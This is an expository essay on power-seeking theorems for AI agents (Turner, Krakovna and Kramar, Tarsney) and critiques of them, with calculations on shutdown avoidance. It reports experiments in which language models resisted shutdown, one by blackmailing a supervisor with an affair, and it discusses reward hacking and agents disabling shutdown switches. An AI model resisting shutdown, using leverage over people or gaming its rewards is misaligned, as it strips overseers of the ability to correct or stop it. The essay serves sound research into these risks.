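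The other limit that Turner and colleagues acknowledge is partial observability. The theorem assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in, but Turner and Tadepalli note that the real world is not fully observable. Suppose the robot in the fork knows what $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ are worth, but the three doors in the hallway look identical and someone has shuffled the rooms behind them. If the robot turns right, it gets a random room, whose expected reward is the average of the three. With independent uniform rewards, this average is higher than the reward of $L$ only half the time, so having three rooms on the right makes turning right optimal no more often than having one room would. If the robot could identify the rooms through windows in the doors before choosing, turning right would again be optimal three times out of four.

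## From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorem describes an agent that knows its environment completely and follows the best possible policy for its reward function. Outside very small environments, no training method reliably produces such an agent. Trained systems make mistakes and may never discover the outcome that best suits their goals. But the proof uses optimality only to infer that swapping the rewards of two options also swaps the agent's preference between them, so it also applies to any other decision process that responds to swaps in this way.

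### Retargetable decision rules

Turner and Tadepalli therefore drop optimality and assume the response to swaps directly. Let $A$ and $B$ be two sets of outcomes, and let $\theta$ be a parameter that steers the agent's decisions, such as a reward function. Write $f(A\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in $A$. The decision process is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if one permutation $\phi$ reverses every preference for $A$:

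$$f(A\mid\theta)>f(B\mid\theta)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)<f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

The counting within each orbit then works as it did for reward functions, and $n$ such permutations whose results never coincide still give a majority of at least $n$ to 1. If we restrict the count to a subset of the parameters, that subset must also contain their permuted versions for the result to hold.

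The parameter can be a number instead of a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a Pac-Man player that reads a number from 1 to 6 and walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number retargets this player towards survival. The argument doesn't apply to a player that walks into the ghost whatever number it reads, because that player can't be retargeted.

They prove the result for seven rules that choose among options, provided that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ and each swap leaves the complete set of options unchanged. In the fork, for example, the rooms have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in one of 24 arrangements. A rule favours the right if it makes the robot more likely to end up there than in $L$.

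| Rule for choosing a room | Right favoured | Left favoured | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Take the worst | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 1 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 2 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw two at random, take the better | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Satisficing: pick at random among rooms worth at least 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Quantilising: pick at random from the top half | 12 | 0 | 12 |

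A Boltzmann chooser picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and $T$ is the temperature, so a higher temperature makes its choices more random. The remaining rule picks at random among the options tied for best, so it is the same as the rule in the top row when no rewards are equal.

All seven rules look only at the expected utilities of the options, and Turner and Tadepalli show that this is enough. As in the earlier proof, permuting the options and the utilities together changes no expected utility, so the agent's probabilities move along with the options. If $\phi$ exchanges $A$ with a copy $A'$ inside $B$, and the agent prefers $A$ under the utilities $\mathbf u$, then

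$$p(A\mid\phi\cdot\mathbf u)=p(A'\mid\mathbf u)\le p(B\mid\mathbf u)<p(A\mid\mathbf u)=p(A'\mid\phi\cdot\mathbf u)\le p(B\mid\phi\cdot\mathbf u),$$

and it prefers $B$ under $\phi\cdot\mathbf u$.

In every row of the table, the robot goes right with probability 3/4, averaged over the 24 arrangements. Each rule distinguishes the rooms only by their rewards, and each room has each reward equally often, so the robot ends up in each room a quarter of the time. A robot that ignored rewards and picked a room at random would go right just as often. The tendency therefore depends on the robot being able to choose among rooms, whether or not it chooses well. A robot that instead picked a door at random at Start would go right only half the time.

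### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this difference with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. They give the player five moves, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the agent takes the opening move with the highest reward. Then at least four times as many reward assignments lead it to choose another move as lead it to choose the ladder. This follows from swapping the ladder's reward with that of each other move. The same majority holds for a simple learner that tries opening moves, estimates their rewards and settles on one.

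If the player will die unless it climbs down, an agent that chooses among first moves still tends to make a different move and die. Because most later outcomes require the player to be alive, an agent that chooses among those outcomes tends to climb down.

For longer plans, they consider an agent that cares only about what is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the player has left the first room, because the player could be in more rooms and have more combinations of items and points. If the agent can reach whichever of these screens has the highest reward, the majority in favour of leaving is at least the number of screens possible after leaving divided by the number possible after staying, rounded down.

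Real training is less thorough. Suppose the final reward depends only on which items the player holds, and each type of item has a fixed value. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of item values can make it leave. The first room has only a key, but an algorithm that could explore three more rooms would find a sword. If it stayed because the key was worth more, swapping the two values would make it leave for the sword. If it could always find the best collection of items, it would leave under any positive values, since it could then hold both. Go-Explore, a later method that remembers promising places and returns to them, can explore much more of the game and should be even easier to retarget by changing the item values.

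Turner and Tadepalli trained no agents for this, so their argument is about what each algorithm could learn. They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since a good training method can teach many different tasks. It seems plausible that better algorithms can be trained to reach more outcomes, but that doesn't mean the tasks people choose will be spread evenly over those outcomes.

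### Whether agents pursue their reward

So far, this report has treated the reward function as the agent's goal. Turner came to reject this view in 2022, and Turner and Tadepalli warn that they use the term loosely. In policy-gradient methods, which are common in deep reinforcement learning, the agent acts, and an algorithm then adjusts its network to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. This procedure does not require the resulting network to represent reward, or to seek it in situations that never came up in training.

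Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button delivers reward, but its training has strengthened tidying, and a robot whose goal is tidiness has no obvious reason to press the button itself. On this view, we may learn little about a trained network by studying the optimal policy for its reward function. Turner later conceded to a critic that thinking in terms of optimal policies had been misguided, and he now takes the theorems to be about goals that an agent uses in its own planning.

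One reply cites systems that search, such as AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves and using learned estimates of who is winning. The further it looks, the more its choice depends on actual wins and losses rather than those estimates. Go programs of this kind give up territory when they are ahead to make victory more certain, as we would expect if they pursue the reward for winning rather than something that usually accompanies it. Turner answers that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from the learned estimates, which may track things that usually accompany winning. But the reply gets stronger as a system plans more, and the theorem matters most for agents that plan.

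Another reply is that a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner had argued that a network could hardly learn to seek reward early in training, when it had no concept of reward. He has accepted the reply and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

Critics also cite reward hacking, where a model scores well in an unintended way, for example by writing the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner distinguishes this from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Turner also notes that when Anthropic trained a model on tasks that led step by step towards editing its own reward function, the model made the edit in far fewer than 1% of trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to obtain reward by any means, but it doesn't show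 what the model was pursuing, because a model with the goal of passing tests and one with the goal of getting reward behave alike in most tasks.

The counting argument depends less on which of these goals an agent has than on whether it has a stable goal at all. Whether a network ranks outcomes by reward or by something it learned in training, we can permute the values it assigns to them. We can't do this for a network that has only habits, with no consistent ranking of outcomes behind them.

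### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider agents whose training produces a goal that may differ from the training reward. They divide states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. They represent a goal as a reward function and call it training-compatible if the agent's behaviour in every state visited in training is optimal for it. They assume the goal learned in training is drawn at random from the training-compatible goals.

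One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both goals that fit the rewards. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the trained agent is in a new state where one action certainly leads to shutdown and the others lead to other new states. The rewards of new states played no part in training, so we can swap them and the goal will still be compatible with training. This assumes that the agent couldn't have reached the new states from the training states by acting differently, a condition Krakovna and Kramar do not list. If an unopened door in the training maze led to a new room, giving that room a huge reward would mean that walking past the door was no longer optimal, so the goal would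 no longer be compatible with training. The assumption holds in CoinRun because the coin does not move during a level.

Their shutdown state pays its reward only once. Other states can pay repeatedly, if the agent can keep coming back to them. They call such states recurrent. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits that the agent can make to one of them, with each visit discounted according to how late it comes. If $V>1$ and all rewards are non-negative, a swap works as follows:

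1. Suppose shutdown is optimal. Its single payment is then at least $V$ times the reward of the recurrent state, so shutdown has the higher reward (unless both rewards are zero).
2. Swap the two rewards. The recurrent state now pays the higher reward, and the agent can collect it $V$ times over.
3. Shutdown pays the lower reward once, so it is no longer optimal.

If $n$ recurrent states satisfy the condition, there are $n$ such swaps. Each swap moves shutdown's high reward to a different state, so no two give the same result. By Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in each orbit therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

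The discount rate determines which states count towards $n$. If a state is $k$ steps away and the agent can stay there, then

$$V=\frac{\gamma^{k-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, this is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away, and at $\gamma=0.99$ for states up to 459 steps away. A more farsighted agent therefore has more alternatives to shutdown that are worth reaching. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, these come to include every reachable recurrent state.

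Giving the shutdown reward only once has a large effect. Take $\gamma=0.9$ and one alternative, a state that the agent can enter at once and stay in, so that $V=10$. If both rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only when its reward is more than ten times the other, which happens 5% of the time. Turner and colleagues let the shutdown reward repeat at every step, which would make shutdown best half the time. If both rewards instead lie between −1 and 0, shutdown ends the losses after one step and is best 95% of the time. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption of non-negative rewards, and it doesn't cover agents that are penalised for every step they take.

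Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent can't return to any training state from the new one. Otherwise, training would already have constrained the rewards of some of its alternatives, and we could no longer swap those rewards freely. The shutdown state has to be new as well. If developers had trained the agent to shut down on request in similar situations, many goals that favour avoiding shutdown would be incompatible with its training.

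The assumption that goals are chosen at random is the hardest to defend. If rewards in new states were arbitrary, an agent in an unfamiliar CoinRun level would head for arbitrary places. Langosco and colleagues saw agents run competently to the end of such levels, which suggests that training carries goals over to new situations systematically. Clark (2026) makes the related point in *The Veto Variable* that the result replaces the idealisation of optimal policies with one about training. The theorem counts the goals that training leaves open, but we would still need to know which of them a particular method tends to produce.

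*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead starts with an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in an MDP and studies how fragile this behaviour is. This question is relevant to a developer who has tested a system and wants to know whether the results will still hold when it is deployed.

### Training on finite episodes

None of these results shows which kind of return a trained system has learned to pursue. Average reward describes an agent that runs forever, whereas developers mostly train language models on finite pieces of text and finite tasks. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word (or part of a word) in existing text. Its predictions don't change the text that follows, so at this stage it can't influence what comes next, and there is no shutdown to avoid. In later stages, developers use reinforcement learning. The model writes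 an answer or works through a task, a person or program scores the result, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often comes at the end of the episode.

Scoring an agent only on its final state is similar to comparing terminal states, because rewards along the way don't count. But the comparison includes only states the agent can reach before the episode ends. If an episode in the fork lasts one step, the robot can finish in $L$ or in Hallway, and with independent rewards from the same distribution, each is best half the time. If it lasts two steps, the robot can reach any of the four rooms, and going right is best three times out of four. Turner and Tadepalli's agent is also scored on its final state, the screen at step 1,000.

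If the score instead adds up rewards along the way, a bonus can determine which action is best. In the earlier example with a reward of 10 in the hallway, the robot should turn right in any episode of up to 90 steps, even though $L$ has the highest reward of any room.

Finite tasks can also give an agent a simpler reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose a model gets one point for each of ten problems it solves, and someone switches it off after the third. It finishes with three points when it could have had up to ten. This reason doesn't depend on how many outcomes remain open. It also disappears once the task is done if the agent cares only about its score in the current episode, because being switched off afterwards doesn't lower that score.

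A model may still learn a goal that extends beyond its training episodes, just as the CoinRun agents learned a goal that extended to new levels. The theorem would then apply to that goal if the other conditions held, but we can't tell from the training objective whether the model has learned such a goal.

### Measurements in gridworlds

The measurements closest to the theorem come from gridworlds, simple environments in which agents move between squares. Edouard Harris measured POWER in such worlds, first for one agent and then for two. The two agents' final goals did not have to conflict, yet on average the agents came to compete over which states were useful as means. On a more complicated map, Harris found that instrumental effects were stronger when the two agents could not occupy the same square. Harris considers the version with a human and an AI a useful model of the long-run limit,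 but not of the transition towards it.

These experiments do not show that a network trained on some other task will go to the squares with high POWER. In many gridworlds the agent can also turn back, so a farsighted agent has nearly equal POWER everywhere, as in the example with three rooms. Consider a corridor of three squares in which the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring square, with independent uniform rewards:

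| Position | POWER as $\gamma\to0$ | POWER as $\gamma\to1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Middle square | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| End square | 2/3 | 3/4 |

A short-sighted agent is better off in the middle, where it can choose from three squares at the next step. In a grid like this, differences in POWER reflect how quickly an agent can reach other squares. Testing the claim about terminal states requires a gridworld with moves the agent can't undo, such as going through a door that locks behind it.

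### Language models and shutdown

Experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026 tested shutdown more directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews several. In one, Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

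Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a more systematic experiment. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the models received a message that the next use of this command would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable models in the test, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

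They then told the models to allow the shutdown, in increasingly explicit terms:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown requests | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Comply even if this interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | – | – | 2% |

(Thorstad gives figures for the stronger instructions only for Grok 4.)

In a follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave three leading models the strengthened request and told them to comply by continuing to ask for the next task. None of the models resisted after this change. Resistance also disappeared when the researchers explained that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace the model, which would be wiped.

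If the models had been protecting themselves, news of their permanent deletion should have made them resist more. The results fit better with models trying to finish a task under conflicting or unclear instructions. Thorstad concludes that the experiment gives little reason to fear resistance in catastrophic situations, partly because no harm was at stake and partly because most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. That conclusion is fair for the runs with explicit instructions. Without them, three models from two companies resisted nearly every time, and people who deploy a model may not think to tell it that shutdown comes first.

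Neither the blackmail experiment nor the maths experiment tests option-counting. In each, the researchers placed a model in a fixed situation, with one task or a small set of instructions, and recorded whether it interfered. They did not vary how many outcomes a model could reach if it kept running, or compare a goal with its permutations. A model could interfere because unfinished work scores badly, because it misread the request, or because it has learned from stories how a threatened machine behaves.

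A direct test would give a model many different goals over a list of outcomes that includes shutdown, with each outcome being the best one for an equal share of the goals. The experimenter would then vary the number of alternatives to shutdown. A model that pursued its goals competently should accept shutdown for about one goal in four when there are three alternatives, and for about one in eleven when there are ten. If it resisted shutdown equally often in both cases, its resistance would have some cause other than the number of outcomes it could still reach.

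## The theorem in the argument that AI agents will seek power

Researchers who worry about advanced AI use the theorem in a longer argument, which ends with AI agents resisting shutdown and gaining power over people. The steps are:

1. If an agent can reach a terminal state and at least two other 1-cycles, all with certainty, then most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere other than that terminal state. *Proved, as Corollary 6.14.*
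2. For an advanced AI agent, shutdown is a terminal state of this kind. *A modelling assumption, which depends on how we describe the agent's states.*
3. Advanced AI agents will plan well enough, and far enough ahead, to behave much as average-optimal policies do. *Partly supported by the later results on retargetable decision rules.*
4. The goals that these agents acquire will be among the majority that favour avoiding shutdown. *Not proved. This needs evidence about how training produces goals.*
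5. Advanced AI agents will therefore resist shutdown. *Follows from the steps above, if the agents can foresee a shutdown and prevent it.*
6. Agents that resist shutdown will also accumulate resources and control. *A conjecture.*
7. They will succeed, and at people's expense, which gives them power over people. *Needs separate arguments about what AI agents can do and whether their interests conflict with ours.*

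The assumption about shutdown requires both a state that the agent cannot leave and some other way for the agent to end up. In the AXRP interview, the host Daniel Filan imagined a version of Pac-Man in which every game ends on the same "game over" screen. All policies then have the same RSD and the same average reward, so an average-optimal agent has no reason to stay alive. Turner accepted this and agreed that an average-optimal agent is then a bad model of how capable agents would behave. The same problem arises for real machines if all of them eventually stop and the reward function doesn't distinguish between the ways they stop.

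Discounting restores the incentive to delay shutdown. Suppose an agent can shut down now, or spend 100 steps in any one of ten other states and then shut down. At $\gamma=0.99$, those 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight. The agent gains by waiting whenever at least one of the ten states has a higher reward than shutdown. If the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the probability of this is 10/11.

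### What the 2021 paper claims

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* extends its argument from terminal states to real agents in a short closing discussion. It considers designers trying to deactivate a misbehaving agent, and warns that average-optimal agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". Here "generally" has to mean "for most reward functions in every orbit", because the theorem covers only those.

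Extrapolating from their results, the researchers conjecture that when the discount rate is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The proofs do not include resources or a second agent.

The paper also states that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power", and it makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI could become plausible. It cautions that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are partially observable. In the AXRP interview that year, Turner said that, for the same two reasons, the paper by itself shouldn't significantly change estimates of real-world risk.

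### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second, stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue those means. The argument about AI depends on the third, much stronger claim that agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

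Money illustrates the gaps between these claims. It would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even fewer people want total control over humanity, and most would find the prospect unappealing.

An MDP represents such scruples only if they appear in the reward function, and even then they may have little effect on average reward. Suppose a robbery takes ten steps and leaves no trace in any later state. A penalty on those ten steps, however large, does not change the long-run average. If the state records that the agent once robbed a bank, the reward function can penalise that record at every later step, and the average reflects the full penalty. Average reward is therefore a poor model of an agent that objects to certain acts and not just to their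 lasting results.

Thorstad then makes three objections to using the theorem in the argument. The first, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, but the argument needs a reason to expect agents to pursue catastrophic amounts of power. On his reading, shutdown avoidance becomes relevant only later, as an answer to people who think we could switch off an agent that was trying to disempower humanity.

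I would be a mistake to conclude that the theorem matters only for agents with such extreme aims.

The corollary applies equally to agents with catastrophic goals and agents with minor flaws, such as a robot that makes tea slightly too often. An agent that resists shutdown is harder to correct whatever its flaw, so ordinary design mistakes become more serious. But the corollary doesn't show what an agent would do to stay in operation. It might disable its operators, or it might do work they are happy with.

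The second objection, threat durability, is that a danger is less worrying if designers can easily remove it. Thorstad's example is Dreamland, the network of harmless states described earlier. But extra states make no difference if the agent values them all alike, so a remedy would have to change what the agent values.

One remedy is attainable utility preservation, an earlier method that Turner describes in the AXRP interview. It penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In one small test environment, the agent would be turned off unless it intervened. With its original reward alone, it prevented the shutdown, but with the penalty added, it let the shutdown happen at many penalty levels. Turner was less hopeful about using the method on very capable systems, partly because competing firms would be under pressure to weaken the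 penalty. How long the threat lasts therefore depends on developers' incentives as well as on what is technically possible.

Thorstad's third objection, which he calls motivational inertness, is the most important. An agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. In his example, an agent in the main environment of the 2021 paper gets a reward of 3 for shutdown, 2 for each of two states in the left room, 1 for each of two states in the right room, and 0 elsewhere. This agent shuts itself down. Across all permutations of its rewards, shutdown is the single best outcome for an average-reward agent in about 19% of cases. That figure doesn't predict what the original agent will do, and it matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other permutations.

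Thorstad doubts it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values gives a possible set of preferences, but not one he narrowly avoided having. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour a crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit one.

The best reply is that a goal can go wrong without being a random permutation. An agent accepts shutdown only if it ranks shutdown above every alternative it can reach, so wrongly ranking a single alternative higher is enough to make it refuse. Suppose training is so reliable that the agent has only a 1% chance of making this error for each alternative. If the errors are independent, the agent ranks shutdown first with probability $0.99^n$ when there are $n$ alternatives. This is about 90% for ten alternatives, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

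But if all the errors have one common cause, the probability stays at 99% however many alternatives there are. The example of the old lady is like this, because someone who understands why robbery is wrong will usually understand why blackmail is wrong too. The disagreement is largely about whether an AI system's mistakes about value are independent or come from a shared understanding that is either sound or unsound. The theorem can't settle this because it doesn't model training.

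### From most reward functions to the one we get

Turner and colleagues define "most" by giving every member of an orbit equal weight, but they acknowledge that some members may be more likely in practice. They argue that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking when the theorem's conditions hold. But we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

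*Counting arguments in AI safety* objects to using equal weights as a substitute for knowledge. It compares unknown AI goals to a random chord of a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we pick two random points on the circumference and join them, but 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius. The correct answer depends on how we choose the chord. An orbit avoids part of this problem because it has a finite number of members, which we can count. But to turn the count into a probability, we still need to know how an agent gets its goal.

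A small preference on the designers' part can change the result a great deal. Suppose an agent can end up in shutdown or in any of ten other end states, with independent rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutdown is best with probability 1/11, or about 0.09. Now suppose that the designers add a bonus $c$ to the reward of shutdown. With probability $c$, this lifts its reward above 1, where nothing can beat it. Otherwise its reward is some $x$ between $c$ and 1, and all ten alternatives are worse with probability $x^{10}$. Therefore

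$$P(\text{shutdown is best})=c+\int_c^1x^{10}\,dx=c+\frac{1-c^{11}}{11}.$$

This is 0.19 for $c=0.1$ and 0.59 for $c=0.5$. The table extends the calculation to more alternatives. Its last column uses exponentially distributed rewards, which have no maximum, and a bonus equal to the mean reward.

| Other end states | Uniform, no bonus | Uniform, $c=0.1$ | Uniform, $c=0.5$ | Exponential, bonus equal to mean |
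|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.191 | 0.591 | 0.246 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.510 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.501 | 0.003 |

With uniform rewards, the probability never falls below $c$, however many alternatives there are. With exponential rewards, the same kind of bonus multiplies the original probability by at most 2.7, so enough alternatives can still make the probability very small. Whether designers can offset a large number of alternatives with a modest bonus therefore depends on how extreme the agent's other values can be.

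None of this contradicts the theorem. If we permute the distribution with $c=0.5$ among the eleven end states, we get eleven distributions, each giving the bonus to a different state. Shutdown is best with probability 0.59 in one of them and about 0.04 in each of the other ten. Most of the orbit favours avoiding shutdown, as the theorem requires, but the designers chose the one distribution that favours shutdown.

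*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* replies that it may still be "hard to specify orbit elements which do not incentivize bad power-seeking". The bonus shows one reason why. If shutdown has the highest reward, the agent shuts itself down at once and does no work, but designers want an agent that works until someone presses a button and then stops. They could treat shutdown on request as a separate state, with reward $r$ at every step, and give a low reward to shutdown without a request. Let $w$ be the best average reward the agent can get by continuing to work, and suppose it can influence whether anyone presses the button. An average-optimal agent then acts to get the button pressed if $r$ is greater than $w$, and prevents anyone from pressing it if $r$ is less than $w$. It has no reason to interfere only if the two are exactly equal.

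This difficulty arises for an agent that maximises a fixed reward function over outcomes, and designers may not build agents that way. In the AXRP interview, Turner mentions agents that choose the action that a model of human approval rates highest. An agent that grades actions directly, without considering their consequences, has no general incentive to keep its options open. Filan replies that people may approve of actions because of what those actions achieve, which could restore the incentive.

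Thorstad also thinks it is easy to exaggerate how hard it is to specify goals. Rewards have been misspecified in real cases. For example, an agent that was supposed to keep tomatoes watered was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, so it put a bucket over its head. But Thorstad points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal of what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

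That answer is evidence that the model understands the instruction as a person would. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do, since a model can describe the right action in a conversation without having to take it. The same distinction appears in the shutdown experiments with later models, where some models kept working when told to allow shutdown, but clearer instructions largely removed the resistance. For such systems, the difficulty may lie more in making instructions clear and training models to follow them than in finding the right numbers for a reward function.

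### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney asks what we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. He wrote partly in response to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and objects that the existing theorems assume too much about rewards and environments. He uses a finite decision tree in which the agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in a final outcome. The agent assigns a utility to each outcome and maximises expected utility. There are no rewards along the way and no discount rate. Each strategy produces a probability distribution over outcomes, which Tarsney calls a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from more lotteries.

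To represent ignorance, Tarsney draws the utilities at random under three conditions. Rearranging the same utilities among the outcomes never changes their probability, no range of utilities is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost never values all outcomes equally. A way of ranking positions in the tree is then instrumentally convergent in one of three strengths, depending on what an agent does when it chooses between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one:

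- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- Strict: the agent is more likely to choose it.
- Absolute: the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Each must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three conditions. Tarsney compares four definitions of "more power":

| The more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the other does, and more | Strict |
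| Every lottery that the other does, with room to improve on each in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | Weak |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve on each in every direction | Strict |

An all-purpose resource such as money might provide this room for improvement if it raises the agent's chance of success whatever the agent wants. Survival fits the first definition if we idealise somewhat, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. The relabelled copies are the closest to the copy condition in the 2021 theorem.

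All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney proves that any ranking that covers every pair must sometimes fail to predict what agents with random goals will choose. The proof uses two positions. With ten outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out one outcome, and the other nine are equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, and each of the others has probability 1/12.

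| Agent's utilities | Ruling out one outcome | Favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses the first position to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please chooses the second to get the one good outcome. Neither position gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent we have.

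The problem mostly disappears when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent that maximises expected utility. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options.

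How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how much power it already has. Suppose there are eleven outcomes with independent utilities spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and treat average values as typical. An agent with absolute power can choose the best outcome and gets 11/12. An agent with no influence, for which every outcome is equally likely, gets 1/2. To gain absolute power, it should accept up to a 45% risk of ending with a utility of 0. But an agent that can already secure any of ten outcomes expects 10/11, and should accept a risk of less than 1% to add the eleventh.

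Tarsney and Thorstad disagree about how much of the thesis is right. Tarsney thinks that power is a convergent instrumental goal in several precise senses, and adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad thinks that the leading arguments fail to establish the version of the thesis that matters. But they agree that the formal results don't show AI to be catastrophically dangerous, and that predicting what particular agents will do often requires substantive information about where their goals come from. Tarsney doesn't argue that real agents' goals will be close to random, and leaves open that these agents will be predictably averse to seeking power.

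### Keeping one's own options and taking away other people's

An agent can keep its own options open without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the order at the same time. Power becomes competitive when people want different things and won't give way.

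In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers agents with randomly selected desires. He finds that they tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, or give them more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

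In the AXRP interview, Filan made a similar point about trade. If one person invents the computer and sells it to others, everyone can do more. Turner replied that many people already compete for power, so they have probably used any easy way to gain it without taking it from someone else. He also cited the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in which an agent may take resources from a region it doesn't care about to use them elsewhere. Both replies go beyond the theorem because they depend on how scarce resources are and what the agent wants them for.

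*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* cites experiments in which agents designed to minimise a person's empowerment behaved as adversaries, while agents designed to maximise it were helpful. Both objectives included the person's options. An agent whose objective covers only its own end states will take people's options into account only as a means, when they affect which of those states it can reach.

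Average reward does give an agent one specific reason to take control away from people. Suppose an operator keeps a shutdown switch and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it at each step, however the agent behaves. Unless the agent disables the switch, shutdown is certain over an unlimited future, and the agent's long-run average reward is the reward of the shutdown state. If the agent prefers some other end state and can disable the switch, an average-optimal policy does so, however small the risk at each step. For a discounting agent with $\gamma=0.99$, the same switch moves only about 1% of the total weight to the shutdown state, so even a small loss of reward from disabling it could make leaving it alone the better choice.
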